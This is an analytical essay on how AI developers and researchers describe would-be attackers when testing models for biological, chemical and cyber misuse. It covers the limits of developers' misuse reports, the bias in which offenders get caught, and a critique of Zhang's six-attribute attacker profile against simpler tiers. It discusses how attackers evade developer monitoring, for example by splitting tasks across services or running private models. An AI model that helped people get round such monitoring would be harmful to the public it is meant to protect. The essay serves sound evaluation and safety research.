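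The absence of novices from the report is even weaker evidence. Anthropic thinks that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, and it chose to report on people whose requests looked plausibly beneficial. An amateur who asked Claude how to make a weapon and was refused would probably not appear in the report.

Anthropic mentions no arrest or prosecution in any of the five cases, so none is a confirmed instance of someone using AI to pursue a CBRN attack. No court or police findings were available for this report, and those files may contain a clearer case that no developer has written about.

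### What developers can see

A developer sees only what people do on its own service. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers combine AI with ordinary tools and may use different companies' models at different stages. A person who asks one chatbot only to translate emails could look unskilled or harmless while doing the difficult work elsewhere.

Some attackers don't need an AI company's service. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that within a year attackers would run models on their own computers and developers would lose sight of them. This was too pessimistic, since Anthropic was still catching spies in 2026. But one Chinese weapons researcher in Anthropic's report was running a private model alongside Claude, and other people who run private models may never have opened an account with an AI company.

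Each archetype's share of caught offenders can also differ from its share of all offenders. Suppose 100 careless novices and 100 careful experts misuse a model, and the developer catches half of the novices but only one expert in twenty. It will find 50 novices and five experts, so 91% of its cases will be novices even though the two groups are the same size. A developer that looks harder for spies could instead overrepresent spies. Outsiders cannot correct for this without knowing how likely the developer was to catch each kind of person.

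The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel, and are not typical. Companies also have commercial reasons to appear vigilant and to make their products look powerful, and Google offers its own models as part of the defence against AI-assisted attacks. These interests don't make the reports false, and outsiders have corroborated parts of them. Microsoft, for example, had already described the Russian group's hotel operation in July 2026. But outsiders can confirm a break-in much more easily than a claim that the attacker depended on AI.

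Developers have to infer both skill and intent from conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Users may also lie about what they have achieved. The people behind the Russian think-tank asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could falsely take credit for, and CNA reports that OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims.

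Police usually search a suspect's chat history after an attack or an arrest, so they learn about people who acted or came close to acting. Developers can also see people who ask questions and give up, but they often don't learn what a banned user does next. Combining police and developer records would give a better estimate of how many people who ask about weapons go on to build them, though it would require both groups to share a great deal of private information.

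### From hacking to weapons

Jackson and colleagues argued that an attacker's skill no longer predicts how complex a cyberattack will be. The cases partly support this, since an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, though it would need automated laboratory equipment to do the same for a biological weapon.

Retrying after a failure also takes much less time and effort on a computer than in a laboratory. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working. A hacker whose software makes 500 independent attempts overnight has a 99% chance of at least one success, while a beginner in a laboratory who can manage five attempts in a year has about a 5% chance. The hacker usually learns at once whether an attempt worked, and his agent can adjust the next one, whereas the beginner may wait days for a result and then misread it.

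Counting AI-assisted hackers also gives almost no information about how often novices would attempt a biological attack, because many of the cyber offenders in the reports wanted money, secrets or publicity and could pursue them from abroad with little risk of arrest. That frequency is the number most needed for Righetti's model.

The evidence about team size may carry over better. If one person with an AI agent can now do work that once took several programmers, a weapons group might also need fewer people for planning, calculations and software. The team in Yemen had apparently used AI in place of some of those people, but it still had to build a rocket that flew properly.

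## What a single label hides and how attribute profiles try to show it

North Korea's remote programmers matched no archetype because they were weak engineers backed by a government. Labels such as "novice" and "expert" work fairly well when an attacker's skill, money and backing rise together. When one trait is higher or lower than the rest, the label can make an attacker look more or less dangerous than he is.

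### Six traits behind the label

Ignoring an expert's field usually makes the risk look too high. An ecologist who has spent ten years counting seabirds and a virologist who grows cells may both have doctorates in biology, but the ecologist would be close to a beginner in the virologist's laboratory. Aum's virologist had a milder version of this problem when he worked with bacteria. Calling such people experts overstates what they can do alone, and it may also understate how much AI helps them, since a scientist from a neighbouring field can follow a technical explanation that a beginner couldn't follow and a specialist wouldn't need.

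Ignoring skill with AI more often makes the risk look too low. A software engineer who has never studied biology counts as a novice under most descriptions, but might get far more from a model than other novices by breaking up a problem and comparing several answers. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models completed more cyber tasks when testers paid for more computing. How much this skill matters depends on how the developer releases the model. Someone who knows how to modify a model has little use for that knowledge if the developer offers only a monitored chatbot. Shanghai AI Lab treats the attacker, or "threat source", as separate from the model's capabilities and from the environment in which people use it.

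Education is also a poor guide to access. A stores manager at a research institute may have no science degree but still be able to enter rooms and order supplies that a postdoctoral researcher elsewhere cannot. An assessor who called the manager a novice would underestimate him, although the manager's colleagues might notice what he was doing.

A single label can also hide an attacker's ability to recruit help. An assessor who rated only Munir Mohammed's own knowledge would have understated what he could attempt with the pharmacist he met online. But anyone a plotter approaches may call the police, so recruiting mainly helps plotters who are good at choosing whom to ask.

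An average for "STEM graduates" can be wrong in either direction because graduates differ in persistence. It overstates the danger from a chemistry graduate who gives up after the first failed experiment and understates the danger from one who repeats the experiment every weekend for a year.

Groups raise a different problem because their members may have different skills. Suppose a project has three stages and a group has three members, each good at a different stage. Each member has a 90% chance of completing their best stage and a 10% chance of completing each of the other two. The average member has about a 37% chance per stage, so an assessor who used that average would give the group about a 5% chance of finishing the project. If each member does their best stage, the group's chance is about 73%.

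But secrecy gets harder as a group grows, because one talkative member can ruin a plot. If each member has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, a group of three will keep its secret 86% of the time and a group of 20 only 36%. A label based on average skill will therefore tend to understate the danger from a small group with complementary skills, and may overstate the danger from a large group that has to hide.

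### Zhang's six attributes

An attribute profile rates an attacker's traits separately instead of summarising them in a single label. Zhang's scheme has six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Assessors are meant to rate every attribute, so a blank shows that they have not considered one. They can enter a range, such as "up to one month", when they are unsure or have several kinds of attacker in mind.

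| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Uses existing chatbots; runs own model; builds tools around models; alters models; extends what the field thinks possible | A vocabulary for sharing information about cyberattackers |
| Domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts; some specific expertise; works independently; intuitive mastery | Theories of skill and tacit knowledge |
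| Organisation | One to four people; about 4–12; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 under central command; 100 or more | Research on the structure of terrorist groups |
| Infrastructure | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; own purpose-built facilities; large-scale facilities | A cybersecurity distinction between owned and borrowed equipment |
| Money | Under $1,000; $1,000–50,000; $50,000–1 million; $1–10 million; over $10 million | Costs of past attacks |
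| Time | Under a day; a day to a week; a week to a month; one to six months; over six months | Planning times of terrorists and durations of network break-ins |

Zhang based the first four rows mainly on theory. The tiers for domain knowledge combine a five-stage model of how adults acquire skills with Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge and Ouagrham-Gormley's three categories of expertise. For organisation, Zhang used a typology that Joshua Kilberg applied to 254 cases in the Global Terrorism Database. Each tier adds one property to the tier below: a leader, then defined roles, then central command, and finally records and procedures that remain when any one member leaves. Zhang also cites research linking the size and connections of terrorist organisations to how many people they kill.

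The infrastructure tiers depend on what attackers can use now, and the money tiers on what they could buy. A doctoral student with a bench in a university laboratory ranks in the second infrastructure tier, because the university could take the bench away. Someone who owned a similar laboratory would rank in the third. Rating infrastructure and money separately distinguishes a technician with good equipment and no budget from a rich amateur without good equipment.

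### The data behind money and time

For the money attribute, Zhang looked for natural clusters in attackers' spending, converted to 2026 dollars. The main source was a Norwegian study of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang added individual cases, from the stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 (at most about $75) to Aum's nerve-agent programme (about $69 million). The attacks of 11 September 2001, the deadliest terrorist attack on record, cost roughly $900,000 and fall in the middle tier.

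Most of these plots used bombs or knives, so their costs may be a poor guide to the cost of a biological weapon. Zhang checked the tiers against the prices of computing and laboratory facilities. Zhang described the top tier as preliminary because so few expensive operations are on record. The cut-offs also don't match other work well. Righetti's lone attackers have between $10,000 and $1 million, a range that overlaps two of Zhang's tiers.

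The planning times come from the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable dates. About 5% of those 272 took less than a day to plan, and 98% ended within three years. Long plots may leave more purchases and meetings for investigators to date, so these cases may overrepresent patient attackers.

Zhang gives the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the cases, as 20 to about 95 days. This must be a mistake, because the quartiles that follow are 20, 95 and 285 days, so the middle half runs from about 20 to 285. A reader who relied on the shorter range would think terrorists much hastier than the data suggest, since half of the cases took more than three months.

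For cyberattacks, Zhang used dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. The security company Mandiant found a median of 14 days in 2025, with 42% of intrusions lasting no more than a week and about 12% lasting more than six months. Dwell time leaves out all preparation before the break-in. It also depends on the victim, because an operation meant to last a year can end in two days if the company is watchful.

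Zhang acknowledges that these sources measure different phases and treats both as proxies. The tier boundaries do not match the quartiles of the terrorism data. Zhang added separate tiers for less than a day and less than a week because AI may speed up attacks.

The scheme therefore distinguishes finely among hasty attackers, but it puts every effort longer than six months in the top tier, whether it lasts seven months or, like Aum's biological programme, about five years. For laboratory work, the longer periods matter more. In the survey that Righetti used, a graduate's estimated chance of success doubled between six months and a year, a difference that Zhang's scheme cannot record.

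### A graduate researcher and a criminal group

Zhang works through two imagined attackers. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology. This person works alone, with a shared university laboratory and very little money, and has pursued the plan for several months. The other is a group of five criminals who want money quickly. They have tools and funds but know little about their targets.

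| Attribute | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| Domain knowledge | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Organisation | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Infrastructure | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| Money | Tier 1 | Tier 3 |
| Time | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |

The researcher and the criminal group would want different things from a model, though an assessor who averaged their tiers would get 2.2 and 2.5 and might reasonably call both "moderately capable". The researcher already understands the subject, so Zhang thinks AI would help more as a planning collaborator than as a source of facts. The criminals need facts about their targets and methods within a week.

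A test of how much AI helps the researcher should therefore recruit people with doctorates or postdoctoral posts instead of second-year undergraduates, and have them complete planning tasks with an AI agent. For the criminals, Zhang suggests using several connected sessions to test how well a model retrieves knowledge and whether it speeds up research on a target. Participants would presumably be comfortable with AI tools and new to the targets' systems. A single test of "moderately capable actors" with either set of participants would provide little evidence about the other attacker.

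The researcher example also shows how a test can go wrong even with a profile. Someone in the third tier for domain knowledge has some specific expertise and can plan an approach, while someone in the fourth can carry out the work and solve problems independently. Many postdoctoral researchers belong in the fourth tier. If they stood in for the profiled researcher in a test, they might succeed more often and need less help from AI than that person would.

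Some of the codes also contradict the descriptions. According to the text, the researcher has hardly used AI beyond consumer chatbots, which is the first tier, but the code is for someone who runs their own model. A tester who followed the code would set participants a different task than a tester who followed the text. The criminals have "intermediate" skill with AI, which is Zhang's name for the second tier, but their code is for the third. They rent their infrastructure, although the third tier is for attackers who own it. These mistakes are easy to correct, but the scheme's designer made them in the only two worked examples.

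### Shorter lists of attackers

Other researchers have used fewer traits or fewer types to describe attackers. In *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse* (2024), Rose, Moulange and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, separated individuals from groups. According to Zhang, they then rated each on four abilities: AI research, training large models from scratch, customising existing models, and biological research.

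Three of these four abilities concern AI, whereas Zhang puts all skill with AI in one row. The finer division would help an assessor who worries about people building or adapting a biological model. Someone who only asks a chatbot questions would probably rate low on all three AI abilities, so the result would depend almost entirely on their biological skill. Zhang values this work but notes that it covers only biology, and wants a scheme that also works for cyberattacks.

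Anterola and colleagues use four tiers for biological attackers, adapted from earlier biosecurity models.

| Tier | Attacker | Relation to developers' thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| BA1 | Novice with basic STEM training | Matches the lower thresholds |
| BA2 | Semi-skilled person with education at master's level | Tests the upper limit of the lower thresholds |
| BA3 | Expert team with doctorates and laboratory access | Matches the upper thresholds |
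| BA4 | State programme | Beyond the upper thresholds |

These tiers are easy to remember and to connect to a policy. But education, team size and laboratory access all change at once between BA2 and BA3. Zhang's graduate researcher has roughly the education of BA2 and the laboratory of BA3, but no team. His case is relevant to the lower threshold if an assessor puts him in BA2, and to the upper one if the assessor puts him in BA3. Tucker and Zilinskas's lone operator, who may have a doctorate and a good laboratory, is hard to classify for the same reason.

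Anterola and colleagues have to keep the number of tiers small because they want to estimate each kind of attacker's chance of success at each stage of an attack. Four tiers and six stages require 24 estimates. They know of no published study that provides such estimates for the whole biological attack chain, measured against an explicit baseline and validated across companies. Zhang's tiers can combine in 12,500 ways, which would require 75,000 estimates across the same six stages. Many combinations are absurd, such as an institution of more than 100 people with less than $1,000, but even a small fraction of them would be far more than any panel of experts could consider.

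### What the profiles still miss

The scheme shows only some of the traits that labels hide. Skill with AI has its own row, insider access counts towards infrastructure, and the time row covers much of persistence. The ability to recruit has no row, because "organisation" describes the people an attacker already works with. Munir Mohammed would have ranked in the lowest tier for organisation both before and after he met the pharmacist.

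A group also gets only one rating for knowledge. The three men accused in Gujarat were a doctor, a student and a tailor, so an assessor would have to rate either the doctor or some average of the three. A range would not solve this, since "between tiers 1 and 3" could equally mean that nobody knows how skilled they are. Zhang also defines the domains as broadly as "biological" and "chemical", so Aum's virologist could still have received a high rating for biology despite being trained in the wrong field.

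The six attributes exclude intent by design, but the names of the two profiles depend on it. Only the word "radicalised" distinguishes the researcher from thousands of harmless graduate students with the same six codes. AI could also change a person's intent without changing any of the six attributes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the belief alone that chatbots make weapons easier to build could attract people who had assumed they could not build them.

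Testing more profiles also costs more. The Boston laboratory trial used 153 people for roughly one kind of attacker and was still too small. Five profiles at that size would need 765 participants. With cheaper tests, a developer could start with one profile and raise each of its six attributes by a tier, one at a time, which takes seven tests. Trying every combination of those changes would take 64. The seven tests would miss cases in which two changes matter only together, such as more money and enough skill to spend it well.

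Nobody has yet published a trial of the scheme. Zhang, whose paper is a master's project, checked it against 13 conditions from a published method for designing classifications and judged that it met them, but a designer's own verdict is weak evidence. Researchers could give the same ten written cases to several assessors and see how often they agree on the tiers. The assessors might well disagree about the Gujarat doctor's knowledge of toxins, or about whether a group of four belongs in the first or second organisational tier. If they often disagreed, two laboratories could publish the same code for different kinds of attacker.

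### The case for simple labels

Zhang answers some of these objections by arguing that developers do not have to agree about attackers, only to describe them in the same terms so that disagreements become visible. Zhang's example is ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Correlations between six agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence arose because the agencies rated different attributes. That supports a common list of attributes, but more than half of the divergence had other causes, which a common list would not have removed.

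A longer list could also make thresholds harder to enforce. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders can check, because a developer with a weak or unverifiable threshold pressures its rivals to relax theirs. For cyberattacks they prefer a yes-or-no boundary, which is harder to dispute than a chosen number. Zhang's scheme has 23 boundaries between tiers, and a developer could dispute any of them.

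Developers could also choose an attacker who makes their model look safe. Suppose a company suspects that its model greatly helps postdoctoral researchers. It could test undergraduates instead, describe them accurately under all six headings, and truthfully report no uplift. Zhang proposes that an independent body record each profile before the results are known, as some medical and economics journals require for experiments. That would stop a company from changing the attacker after seeing the results, but not from choosing a convenient one at the start. The proposed audits would check that a developer had covered all six attributes and followed its own plan, and a developer could do both while testing an attacker who poses little threat.

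People who fit a single label are also easier to count. Righetti took his number of STEM graduates from degree statistics, but no government counts people who have graduate training in microbiology, a shared laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months to spare. Zhang's profile would help someone design an experiment, but without a count of the people who fit it, nobody could scale the result up to estimate the risk.

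A simple label can be clear. CSET describes "scientifically naive users" as people with no or very basic scientific knowledge or hands-on laboratory experience. The Boston trial's limit of two weeks' practice is even easier to check. Developers could make "novice" equally clear by describing one person in a sentence or two.

A single label suits a risk threshold, because developers use the threshold to decide when to act and need a short description that an outsider can also apply. An attribute profile is more useful in a report on an experiment, where readers need to know whom the participants resembled and describing the six attributes would take half a page. Such a profile would have filled the gap in Anthropic's account of the contractors in its Claude Opus 4 trial.
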